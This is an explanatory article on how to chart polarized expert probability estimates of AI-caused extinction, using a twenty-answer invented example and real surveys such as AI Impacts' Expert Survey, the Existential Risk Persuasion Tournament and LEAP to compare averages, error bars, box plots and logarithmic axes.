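# Visualizing polarized and multimodal distributions of expert probability estimates

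## What a set of expert probabilities contains

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a field for numerical judgments about things that nobody can measure. Researchers use it for events that could happen only once and have no past cases to count, such as human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). A survey team asks dozens or thousands of people the same question, records a probability from each, and then must decide how to plot the results.

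Drawing the answers is the hard part because they can be very far apart. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, seven participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. By one reader's calculation from the published answers, 5% of the remaining estimates were below about one in a million and another 5% were above 37%. Those two values differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, while most everyday charts work well for numbers that differ by a factor of two or ten.

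An *estimate* is the probability that one respondent gives for an event. The *distribution across respondents* is how different people's estimates are spread over the probability scale. The wording of the question fixes the event, the deadline and any conditions, so small changes in wording can make two sets of estimates hard to compare.

### Four surveys of AI risk

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is by far the largest such survey. The research project AI Impacts runs it among people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024; AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 waves and reports medians of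 5% or 10% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Between 41% and 51% of the 2023 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on which of three wordings they saw. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, according to its *FAQ*, and about 15% of the researchers it contacted took part. A separate question, on "extremely bad" long-run outcomes of human-level AI, had a median of 5% in 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and again in 2022 and 2023.

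The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and paid them to forecast and to argue with one another (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts, who belonged to a group of 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk. (The median among a further 15 experts on existential risk in general was 4.75%.) *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts.

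The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The panel's ninth wave, which closed in June 2026, included a question about AI directly causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of living people die within five years. The median expert probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

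The smallest of the four dates from February 2026, when organisers polled people about to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%. The mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

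These medians range from 0.38% to 25%, but the events differ too much for the medians to rank the groups by how worried they are. One figure concerns extinction alone, another adds disempowerment, a third concerns mass death, and the Summit question did not mention AI. Who answers matters at least as much as the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted one of the Expert Survey's questions, which had drawn a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 AI researchers, and put it to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5%. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, along with changed wording, an answer format that offered ranges instead of a free choice of number, and the two years between the surveys.

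### Disagreement and personal uncertainty

A 20% chance of extinction fully expresses a respondent's uncertainty about whether extinction will happen, because a yes-or-no event has only two outcomes and one number fixes the probability of both. The respondent may think anything from 5% to 35% is defensible but has to give a single figure, and the survey data don't record the range. The data therefore can't distinguish a carefully considered 20% from a casual guess of 20%.

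The width of a chart of many people's estimates for such an event therefore shows only how much they disagree. Suppose everyone in a group of twenty answers 50%. Each person is as uncertain as possible, yet the chart shows a single spike with no width. If ten instead answer 0% and ten answer 100%, the mean is still 50% and nobody is uncertain, but the chart is as wide as the scale allows.

Disagreement is itself a mixed bag. Some of it concerns the meaning of the question: one Summit respondent put extinction alone below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, while another wondered how far most people control their own lives even today. Some may come from unequal knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts with strong technical skills had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so a low estimate may reflect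 a considered rejection of the arguments or a first encounter with them. How much this matters for the overall picture is doubtful, though. In the 2023 Expert Survey, the respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, as AI Impacts points out. (Equal medians do not rule out different spreads.)

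When the question concerns a quantity, such as a date, one person can hold a whole distribution, with some chance of an early year and some of a late one. For each milestone in the Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from every respondent, fitted a smooth distribution to each person's three pairs, and averaged the distributions. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the resulting curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. That twenty-year spread reflects both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. The average curve alone can't separate the two, because twenty people who are each very uncertain about the date can produce the same curve as twenty confident people who disagree with one another.

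An online exchange about the Summit survey shows how easily the two get confused. Attendees had also given the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI being able to automate more than 90% of the job roles of 2025, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. One reader objected that this range understated the true variance, and cited the personal forecasts for superintelligence of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Their forecasts spanned 168 and 137 years, respectively, between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Another reader replied that each of those forecasts described one person's beliefs, while the survey collected many people's medians. The second reader was right, because if every attendee had held Kokotajlo's exact forecast, their medians would have been identical and the chart would have shown no spread.

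In the 2023 Expert Survey, the middle half of respondents' median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120, a far wider range than the Summit's five years. This comparison is fairer because it uses medians on both sides, so the difference in width reflects how much respondents disagreed, though the two groups were different people considering slightly different events.

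Charts also show a third kind of spread, which measures neither of these things. Grace and colleagues drew a 95% confidence interval around their average curve, and it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They warn in the caption that the larger sample made their estimate of the average respondent's view more precise, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged. Similarly, when someone remarked on how narrow the intervals in the tournament's results looked, a commenter explained that they covered what the median member of each group would forecast and left out each forecaster's own uncertainty.

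### Twenty invented estimates

Real data sets differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to see what a chart format adds or removes. A small fictitious one is easier to handle. Imagine that twenty experts have each given a probability for the same catastrophe, and that their answers, in rising order, are these:

0, 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 50%, 90%

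These answers are invented, but they share some features of real ones: an answer of exactly zero, several very small numbers, and *heaping*, the clustering of answers on round figures such as 10% and 50%.

A reader may want to know where the middle of such a set is, how wide the set is, and whether the experts fall into camps. Even the middle is hard to summarize. The median, which has half the answers on either side, is 3%, halfway between the tenth and eleventh answers. The mean is 14.8%. Nine of the twenty experts, or 45%, put the risk at 10% or more. All three summaries are correct, but they leave quite different impressions. No expert answered 3% or 14.8%. The answers nearest the median are 1% and 5%, from the only two experts with anything like a middling view.

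The middle half of the answers runs from 0.01% to 20%, a range of just under 20 percentage points in which the upper figure is 2,000 times the lower. The absolute difference matters to somebody who will multiply the probability by a number of lives. The ratio is more useful for comparing the arguments behind the estimates, because an expert at 0.01% and one at 1% have very different views of the world, even though less than one percentage point separates them.

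The distinction between disagreement and personal uncertainty can also be put into figures here. Write pᵢ for the estimate of person i, as a fraction, and p̄ for the mean. Suppose that a decision-maker adopts p̄ as a forecast. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p̄ is p̄(1 − p̄), and it splits exactly in two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first term on the right is the experts' average individual uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. For the twenty estimates, the equation is 0.126 = 0.072 + 0.054, so disagreement accounts for about 43% of the total. If all twenty experts had answered 14.8%, the total would still be 0.126, but the disagreement term would be zero. A chart of the estimates shows the spread behind the disagreement term, but readers have to infer individual uncertainty by remembering that a dot at 50% represents a very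 uncertain expert and a dot at 0.0001% a very sure one.

### Peaks and camps

A *mode* is a local peak in a distribution as drawn on a given axis. A distribution with two modes is *bimodal*, and one with several is *multimodal*. Respondents are *polarized* when they fall into camps whose estimates lie far apart, with few people in between. A second peak can appear without a second camp, though writers often treat it as proof of one. Two camps can also produce a distribution with only one peak.

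The twenty estimates are polarized, with nine people at 0.1% or below, nine at 10% or above, and two in between. On an ordinary percentage axis, the nine low answers all fall within a tenth of a percentage point of zero, while the nine high ones are spread over eighty points. A smoothed curve then shows one tall peak at the left and a long thin tail, with perhaps a low bump where two people chose 50%, because the high answers are too spread out to form a sizable peak. On a logarithmic axis, which gives equal room to every tenfold step, the same estimates form two clear clusters.

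Groups can also merge into a single peak because their answers overlap. If two equally large groups have normally distributed answers with the same standard deviation, their combined distribution has two peaks only when the means are more than two standard deviations apart. Specialists and generalists could therefore differ substantially on average and still form one peak. Such a population is not polarized in the strict sense, since many people give answers in the middle, but a reader who looks only for peaks will miss that there are two groups.

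A chart can just as easily show two peaks when the experts aren't split into two camps. If half of a panel answers 5%, the other half answers 10%, and nobody answers 7%, the chart is bimodal. The peaks reflect a preference for round numbers among people who more or less agree.

The Summit survey is a real case where it is unclear whether opinion was polarized. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with a secondary cluster at 50% and above, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. The high answers could come from a camp of pessimists or be the upper end of a wide range of opinion. The median was 25% and the upper quartile, the value with a quarter of the answers above it, was 50%, so roughly fifteen people answered from 25% to 50%. These summary figures would be the same whether those answers were spread evenly, leaving no gap and hence no polarization, or were mostly exactly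 25% or exactly 50%, leaving a gap between the two.

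## Medians, means, error bars and boxes

Most published charts of expert probabilities show a few summary statistics instead of the individual answers, typically a mark for an average and a line for some kind of spread. This works well when the answers cluster around one value. When they form separate clusters, the average can be a probability that almost no expert gave, and the length of the line may be a poor measure of how much the experts disagree.

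### Three averages

The twenty estimates have a median of 3% and a mean of 14.8%. Analysts who work with numbers of very different sizes often prefer a third average, the *geometric mean*. It is the nth root of the product of the n estimates, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting the result back. One of the estimates is zero, which makes the whole product zero, so the analyst has to choose how to treat it, and the data can't show which choice is right. Dropping the zero gives a geometric mean of about 0.63% for the other nineteen estimates. Replacing it with one in a million gives 0.40% for all twenty, and replacing it with one in a billion gives 0.29%.

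These averages differ so much because they are sensitive to different experts' estimates. The high camp determines the mean almost entirely. Three experts, at 50%, 50% and 90%, account for 64% of the total, and if all nine members of the low camp changed their answers to exactly zero, the mean would fall only from 14.81% to 14.80%. The geometric mean responds to ratios, so it falls by about 11% when any one expert cuts an estimate tenfold, whether from 90% to 9% or from 0.001% to 0.0001%.

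The median depends only on the order of the answers. If the expert at 90% moves to 100%, or types an extra digit by mistake, the median does not change. Statisticians call this robustness, and it is the main reason surveys report medians.

In a polarized set, though, the median sits in the gap between the camps, where a few more answers can move it a long way. If three more experts join the panel and all answer 10%, the median rises from 3% to 10%. If they all answer 0.1% instead, it falls to 0.1%. These two medians differ by a factor of a hundred, while the corresponding means are 14.2% and 12.9%. Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it is sensitive to the balance between the camps, which may depend only on who responded to the invitation.

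The right average depends on its purpose. Someone who trusts all twenty experts equally and wants an expected number of deaths needs the mean, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability. Someone who wants a typical order of magnitude might choose the geometric mean, but will have to explain why it leaves out the estimate of zero.

### What a bar can measure

The error bars drawn around an average can show any of several measures, and they look the same whichever one is used. One is the *standard deviation*, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean. For the twenty estimates it is 23.8 percentage points, so a bar of one standard deviation on each side of the mean would run from −9% to 39%. A probability cannot be negative, which suggests that a symmetrical bar suits these answers badly.

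The *standard error* measures how precisely the survey has pinned down the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents:

standard error = s / √n = 23.8 / √20 = 5.3 points

A bar of one standard error on each side runs from 9.5% to 20.1%. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it is about twice as long.

If every answer were copied a hundred times, the panel would have 2,000 members, but the two camps, their proportions and the gap between them would stay the same. The standard error would fall to 0.5 percentage points, and the error bar would shrink to a range of 14.3% to 15.3%, which contains none of the 2,000 answers.

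A *percentile bar* runs between two percentiles of the answers themselves, such as the 10th and 90th, or the 25th and 75th, which enclose the middle half. Copying every answer would not change the bar.

| Summary | Twenty answers | Each answer copied 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3% | 3% |
| Mean | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Geometric mean without zeros | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Standard deviation | 23.8 points | 23.2 points |
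| Standard error of the mean | 5.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Middle half | 0.01% to 20% | 0.01% to 20% |
| 10th to 90th percentile | about 0.001% to 50% | about 0.001% to 50% |

(The standard deviation changes slightly because the usual formula includes a correction for small samples.)

Medians can have confidence intervals too. One way to estimate them is *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new samples at random from the answers, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the median varies. For the 2022 forecasting tournament, Grace and colleagues quote bootstrapped 95% intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts'. These intervals concern only the medians, so a superforecaster's answer of 5% would not be unusual just because it fell far outside the superforecasters' interval.

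### Why a box hides two camps

A box plot summarizes a set of answers with five or more numbers. The box covers the middle half of the answers, and a line inside it marks the median. In the most common version, "whiskers" extend from the box to the furthest answers within one and a half box lengths of it, and any answers beyond the whiskers appear as separate points, called outliers.

For the twenty estimates on a percentage axis, the box runs from 0.01% to 20%, with the median line at 3%. The whisker rule sets an upper limit of 49.985%, so the upper whisker stops at 30% and the estimates of 50%, 50% and 90% count as outliers, although the two 50% estimates exceed the limit by only 0.015 percentage points. If the same rule is applied to the logarithms of the estimates, leaving out the zero, there are no outliers, so whether an estimate counts as an outlier depends partly on the axis.

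A box plot hides the gap between the camps. If the seventh to fourteenth answers, in rising order, were instead 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 5%, the number of experts with middling views would rise from two to eight out of twenty, and the panel would no longer be polarized. But the quartiles, median, whiskers and outliers would not change, so the two box plots would be identical. The box shows the range that contains half the respondents, but not where they fall within it. *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) also notes that a one-peaked and a two-peaked distribution can share a box plot.

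Montalcini and Rousseeuw (2026), in *The bixplot*, adapt the box plot to data with more than one peak. Their software first tests whether the data plausibly have a single peak. It uses Hartigans' dip test, which measures the largest vertical distance between the cumulative curve of the data and the closest cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution. If that distance is too large to attribute to chance (at the 1% level, by default), the software divides the data into clusters that don't overlap, each with at least three different values. It tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one that separates them best. Each cluster gets its own small box plot inside its own density curve, and a short line marks every data point. In one example, the method splits the bill lengths of penguins on one Antarctic island into two groups that an ordinary density display had shown less clearly.

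With its default settings, it would not search for camps among the twenty estimates, because it looks for clusters only in sets of at least 30 values. The limit is sensible, since small samples produce clumps by chance.

In larger surveys, the problem is heaping, where many people give the same round number and the cumulative curve climbs in steps. The cumulative curve of a one-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak. In the panel of 2,000, 20% of the answers are exactly 0.01% and 15% are exactly 10%. No one-peaked curve can match both jumps, so the panel's curve must be at least 7.5 percentage points from any such curve, far more than chance would produce in a sample of that size. The test would therefore reject a single peak because of the round numbers alone, whether or not the respondents fall into separate camps.

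The clusters also depend on the scale. If the clustering rule had to divide the twenty estimates in two, it would put everyone up to 20% in one group and the four highest answers in the other. On a logarithmic scale, with the zero left out, it would split the estimates between 0.1% and 1%, much closer to where most people would see the divide. Montalcini and Rousseeuw present the bixplot as a tool for exploring data and warn against treating its clusters as confirmed. That warning is important for expert probabilities, but a bixplot can at least show possible camps, which a box plot never does.

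### Summary marks in two AI surveys

Grace and colleagues plot answers to the 2023 Expert Survey's three extinction questions with medians in one panel, means in another, and error bars of one standard error. Of the 1,321 people given one wording, 47% put the probability at 10% or more, as did 51% of the 661 given another and 41% of the 655 given the third. But a reader who sees an average of around 5% or 10% with a short error bar could easily conclude that most researchers hold roughly that view.

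For the wording with 1,321 respondents, the error bar on the mean had to be short, however divided the researchers were. The mean was 16.2%, so disagreement would have been greatest if 16.2% of people had answered 100% and everyone else zero. Even then, the standard deviation would have been 37 points and the standard error only about one point. In 2022 the same question had only 149 respondents, so the same spread of opinion would have produced a bar three times as long.

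Grace and colleagues describe the shares above in one passage as the people who gave more than 10%, and elsewhere as those who gave at least 10%. The 51% figure must refer to those who gave at least 10%, because if a majority had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%. The difference is large when answers are heaped. Among the twenty estimates, 45% are at or above 10% and only 30% are above it. Murphy and colleagues, who report the forecasts of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), had the same problem when they counted the experts who expected AI to score at least 90% on a mathematics benchmark. They averaged the share strictly above the threshold and the share at or above it.

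A median can also stay the same when opinions change. On the Expert Survey's question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, the median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

LEAP's main charts of forecasts over time use bars to show the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' median forecasts at each date. According to the caption, these are not confidence intervals. Percentiles are better for showing disagreement, because recruiting more experts would not in itself narrow the range. The bars leave out each expert's uncertainty about their own forecast, which LEAP collects separately for quantities such as the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. For that question, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to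 30%. The median expert's own lower and upper quartiles were 9% and 28%. Murphy and colleagues also pooled all the experts' personal distributions into one, whose middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. The first range describes disagreement, the second personal uncertainty, and the third a mixture of both, though all three could look similar as bars on a chart.

Even a correctly calculated average misleads if it is labeled as the wrong quantity. When LEAP's first report came out in November 2025, it said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030, so the 23% was an average of predicted vote shares.

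In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that even a perfectly rational respondent can give different numbers for an expected vote share and a probability. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to recognize it if it happens and 20% to wrongly report it if it doesn't. That expert's expected vote share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Respondents may well have confused the two, and at least one, a superforecaster, said he had. Nobody can now tell how many gave a vote share and how many gave a probability.

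The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text that same month to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". The institute defended the question by arguing that it can score a forecast of a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. It also argued that the mistake barely affected the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that the rest of the report does not depend on this question.

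LEAP generally uses medians, but it reasonably used means here because each expert's three shares add up to 100% and means preserve that sum. The median was 20%, close to the mean of 23%, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 30%. The report gave the mean a narrow confidence interval, 22.1% to 23.7%, although it was doubtful what the 23% meant.

### Experiments on misread bars

Readers often have to guess what an error bar stands for. Correll and Gleicher found 46 papers with charts of averages in four years of a leading visualization conference, and 22 had unlabelled error bars. In a 2012 count in the journal *Nature Methods*, 49% of error bars showed standard errors and 42% showed standard deviations (cited in Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020, *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*). In the panel of 2,000, a reader who mistook one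 for the other would be off by a factor of 45.

Labels help less than one might hope. Hofman and colleagues told online participants that they would compete in a game of sliding boulders across ice, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars", and could rent a better boulder. Ordinary boulders slid 100 metres on average and the better one 104, but individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the better boulder won only 57% of the time. Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, calculated from 1,000 slides each. The others saw intervals that covered 95% of individual slides.

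The analysis included 1,743 people. Those who saw confidence intervals estimated their chance of winning with the special boulder at 86% on average, compared with 67% for those who saw the spread of individual slides. They were also willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder, compared with 50 in the other group, though the expected gain was worth 17.5. Adding both kinds of interval to the caption only narrowed the gap in payment to 72 against 54, so the picture apparently influenced people more than the text did.

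The result most relevant to charts of expert opinion comes from a second experiment, in which Hofman and colleagues asked 1,830 people to draw the distribution of slides they expected. People judged the averages well whichever chart they had seen. But those who had seen confidence intervals drew distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, compared with about 17.5 for those who had seen individual variation. The true value was 15.3. Stretching the axis to make the confidence intervals look small helped only a little.

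The participants were laypeople judging boulders, so applying the result to expert surveys is an inference. It seems a safe one, because the standard error relates to the spread of opinions just as it does to the spread of slides, and a reader who mistakes the standard error for the spread will think the experts agree more than they do. Zhang, Heck and colleagues followed up in 2023 with three preregistered experiments, reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, and found that experts also confuse uncertainty about an average with variation in individual outcomes.

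The shape of the mark also matters. Correll and Gleicher ran three experiments with a total of 240 participants, each of whom judged 36 charts. In one, people saw a single average with a margin of error, such as a candidate's share in a poll, and a red dot for a possible result above or below it. When the top of a solid bar marked the average, people rated a dot inside the bar as more likely than a dot the same distance above it. They showed no significant bias of this kind with symmetrical displays, including a modified box plot. When participants compared two averages, bar charts also made them slightly more confident than other displays did (5.21 on a seven-point scale, against 5.02 to 5.07).

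This bias might happen to help when estimates are skewed. Fourteen of the twenty experts gave answers below the mean of 14.8%, so a reader who imagines most of the panel inside the bar is right. But the same reader will tend to discount the six experts above it, whose answers account for most of the mean.

Removing the error bars doesn't solve the problem. When Correll and Gleicher moved the margin of error into text below the chart, people drew the expected conclusion in 62% of trials, down from 92%, and their confidence rose.

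### The case for a few numbers

The main charts of a survey with dozens of questions can't show every answer. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 AI milestones and received around 250 forecasts for each, or nearly 10,000 in total. A single figure with one mark per milestone per year lets readers quickly see which dates moved between 2022 and 2023. A row of box plots likewise lets them compare many sets of answers quickly.

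Repeated surveys depend on summaries even more, because the respondents and their number can change from one wave to the next. In 2026, LEAP for the first time asked the same question in two waves, about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). Medians allow waves to be compared without a few extreme answers dominating the result. A news story can also quote a median in a sentence, which it can't do with a chart.

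The easiest improvement is to quote a range of answers along with the average. "A median of 3%, with the middle half from 0.01% to 20%" still doesn't reveal the camps, but it makes clear that the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues do this in their footnotes, where they give the middle half of the experts' forecasts and, if they collected it, the experts' personal uncertainty. A chart can show the average on top of a fuller picture of the answers. An eye-catching average may draw attention away from the spread, but the effect seems modest. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested eight designs and found that adding averages to displays of uncertainty biased people's judgments only slightly.

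## The probability axis: linear, logarithmic and log-odds

In a chart of individual probability estimates, the choice of axis scale can determine whether the camps are visible. Counting the twenty estimates in two ways shows this.

With bins ten percentage points wide, and any answer on a boundary counted in the higher bin, the counts from 0% upward are 11, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1. As bars, they form one spike at the left edge and a ragged tail. The first bar contains all nine members of the low camp and both of the experts with middling views, so the gap between the camps falls inside that bar and can't be seen.

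Now use *decades*, bins in which the upper edge is ten times the lower. Zero belongs to no decade and has to stand apart. From 0.0001% upward, the other nineteen answers give counts of 1, 1, 4, 2, 2 and 9. There are two peaks, one between 0.01% and 0.1% and one at 10% and above. (The width of the bins also affects what appears, as in any histogram.)

On a logarithmic axis of probabilities, or *log-probability axis*, each tenfold increase in probability takes up the same width. A third option is a *log-odds axis*, which shows the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so it sits at ln(1/9), or about −2.2. A probability of 1% sits at −4.6, 50% at 0, 90% at +2.2 and 99% at +4.6.

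Below about 10%, the log-probability and log-odds axes barely differ, because 1 − p is close to 1. They diverge as p approaches 1. The step from 90% to 99% is as long as the step from 1% to 10% on a log-odds axis, but takes up only 4% of a decade on a log-probability axis.

Suppose that a chart of the twenty estimates runs from the lowest answer above zero to the highest. The three axes divide its width like this:

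| Stretch of the scale | Linear | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low camp without the zero, 0.0001% to 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 43% |
| Between the camps, 0.1% to 10% | 11% | 34% | 29% |
| High camp, 10% to 90% | 89% | 16% | 27% |

The linear axis gives almost all of its width to disagreements within the high camp, so it isn't neutral. The log-probability axis gives half of its width to disagreements within the low camp, some of which may reflect little more than how many zeros an expert chose to type.

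Unlike the log-probability axis, the log-odds axis is symmetric around 50%. If a survey had asked the twenty experts for the probability that the catastrophe will *not* happen, the log-odds chart would flip from left to right. The log-probability chart would change completely, because the low camp's answers would all lie between 99.9% and 100%, a range less than a thousandth of a decade wide.

On a log-odds axis, the distance between two experts' estimates shows how strong the evidence would have to be to bring one expert round to the other's view. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule multiplies the odds by a factor that measures the strength of the evidence, and so adds the logarithm of that factor to the log-odds. Moving an expert from 0.01% to 10% takes evidence about 1,111 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming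 as if it isn't, while moving one from 10% to 90% takes a factor of only 81.

Few people read log-odds fluently, though, and extinction surveys attract few answers close to 100%. A log-probability axis is usually good enough for them.

### Why peaks move

The difference between the two counts follows from a short piece of algebra. Let f(p) be the density of answers on a linear axis, meaning the share of respondents per unit of probability. Now plot each answer at a new position y = g(p), where g always increases. The people between p and p + dp are the same people as those between y and y + dy, and dy = g′(p) dp. Their share cannot change, so the new density h must satisfy h(y) dy = f(p) dp, and therefore

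h(y) = f(p) / g′(p)

Changing the axis from p to g(p) multiplies the density f(p) by 1/g′(p), a factor that varies along the scale. For a log-probability axis in decades, g(p) = log₁₀ p and g′(p) = 1/(p ln 10), so the new density is h = 2.303 × p × f(p). For a log-odds axis, g′(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), so h = p(1 − p) × f(p).

Of the twenty estimates, four fall between 0.01% and 0.1%, a range of 0.09 percentage points, or about 44 estimates per point. Nine fall between 10% and 100%, or 0.1 per point. On the linear axis, the low range is 444 times as dense as the high one. Converting to the log-probability axis scales density by p, which is about a thousand times larger in the high range, so the high range becomes the denser of the two.

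A smooth density peaks where its slope is zero. On the linear axis that means f′(p) = 0, while on the log-probability axis the slope of p × f(p) must be zero, which happens where f′(p)/f(p) = −1/p. A point that meets one condition usually doesn't meet the other. For example, if a panel's answers thin out exponentially from zero with a mean of 10%, the density on the linear axis is highest at zero and falls from there, but the density on the log-probability axis has a single peak at exactly 10%. A writer could therefore report that the same panel's opinion clusters near zero or around 10%, depending on which chart they used.

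A log-probability axis makes even evenly spread answers look peaked. If estimates were uniform from 0% to 100%, 90% of them would fall in the top decade, from 10% to 100%, and 9% in the next. The right-hand bar in the second count of the twenty estimates is therefore tall partly because its decade covers ninety of the hundred percentage points. The left-hand peak is better evidence of a camp, because the decade from 0.01% to 0.1% contains four of the twenty answers, and a uniform spread would put an average of 0.02 there.

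Because g always increases, changing the axis preserves the experts' ranking, and nine of the twenty are at or above 10% on any axis. It also preserves quantiles, except those interpolated between two different estimates. The median of the twenty estimates, for example, is halfway between 1% and 5%, which is 3% on a linear axis but 2.2% on a logarithmic one.

### A distribution with two peaks, or one

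An exact case shows how far a shape can depend on the axis. Imagine a very large panel whose answers follow the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a textbook curve with the density

f(p) = 1 / (π√(p(1 − p)))

On a linear axis, this distribution is U-shaped, and most people would call it polarized on sight. The density is 0.64 at 50%, rises to 3.2 at 1% and 99%, and grows without limit towards both ends. About 20% of the panel answer below 10%, about 20% answer above 90%, and only 13% answer between 40% and 60%.

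The density on a log-odds axis is the linear-axis density multiplied by p(1 − p), which gives √(p(1 − p))/π. It has a single peak of 0.16 at 50% and falls to 0.03 at 1% and 99%. The U has become a single hump, centred where the density was lowest on the linear axis. On a log-probability axis, the density rises all the way to 100%.

The hump appears because the log-odds axis spreads the extreme answers over an infinite distance on either side, while the answers near 50% stay close together. Every Beta distribution has exactly one peak on a log-odds axis, at its mean. The panel's quartiles are 14.6% and 85.4% on all three axes, so half of its members still lie outside that range.

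A statement that expert opinion is "bimodal" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale of the probability axis. The number of experts who gave answers in a stated range does not depend on that scale, although someone still has to choose the range.

### The tournament's estimates redrawn

The report on the 2022 forecasting tournament showed answers as dots and boxes on an axis that hid most of the disagreement. In the plot for AI-caused extinction by 2100, roughly half of the superforecasters formed a clump next to 0% because their median was 0.38%, and readers could easily mistake that clump for agreement.

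An analyst later used the raw data to plot a histogram of the base-ten logarithms of the same 88 superforecasters' answers. On this scale, the clumped answers spread out. The highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

That ratio depends on only two people's answers, and mostly on the lower one. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) gives statistics for all 163 participants who answered the question. The lowest answer above zero is about one in 100 billion over the whole period, and the highest is about 92%. Probably nobody can tell a one-in-100-billion chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, so a hundredfold change in the ratio would mean very little. The ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles, about 390,000, is more robust.

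Grilo reports these statistics as annual risks, which in effect adds another axis. A total risk P over 78 years becomes 1 − (1 − P)^(1/78) per year. This divides a tiny probability by about 78 but reduces 92% only about 29 times, to 3.19%. Anyone can convert a percentile back to the whole period, because the conversion keeps the forecasters in the same order. However, the ratio between the percentiles is 489,000 in annual terms and smaller over the whole period. Converting the mean annual risk of 0.120% requires the individual answers.

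The analyst's other histograms help show what a logarithmic axis does by itself. Superforecasters' answers on extinction through nuclear war formed a rough single hump around one in a thousand, so the axis does not split every set of answers into clusters. The AI experts' answers on AI-caused extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude, far more than most of the same group's answers for 2100. On a linear axis, the 2030 answers would probably have looked less spread out than those for 2100, because the experts' median for 2030 was only 0.02% and most of the dots would have overlapped.

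### Exact zeros

Grilo found that seven of 163 participants put the probability of AI-caused extinction at exactly zero, and that six of the seven were superforecasters. Ten of 161 answers on nuclear extinction were also zero. A log-probability axis can't show these answers, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A log-odds axis can't show 0% or 100%.

A forecaster who answers zero may regard the event as impossible or may have rounded down from a negligible chance. One participant later recalled a teammate who held that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world, a belief that would make zero a sincere answer.

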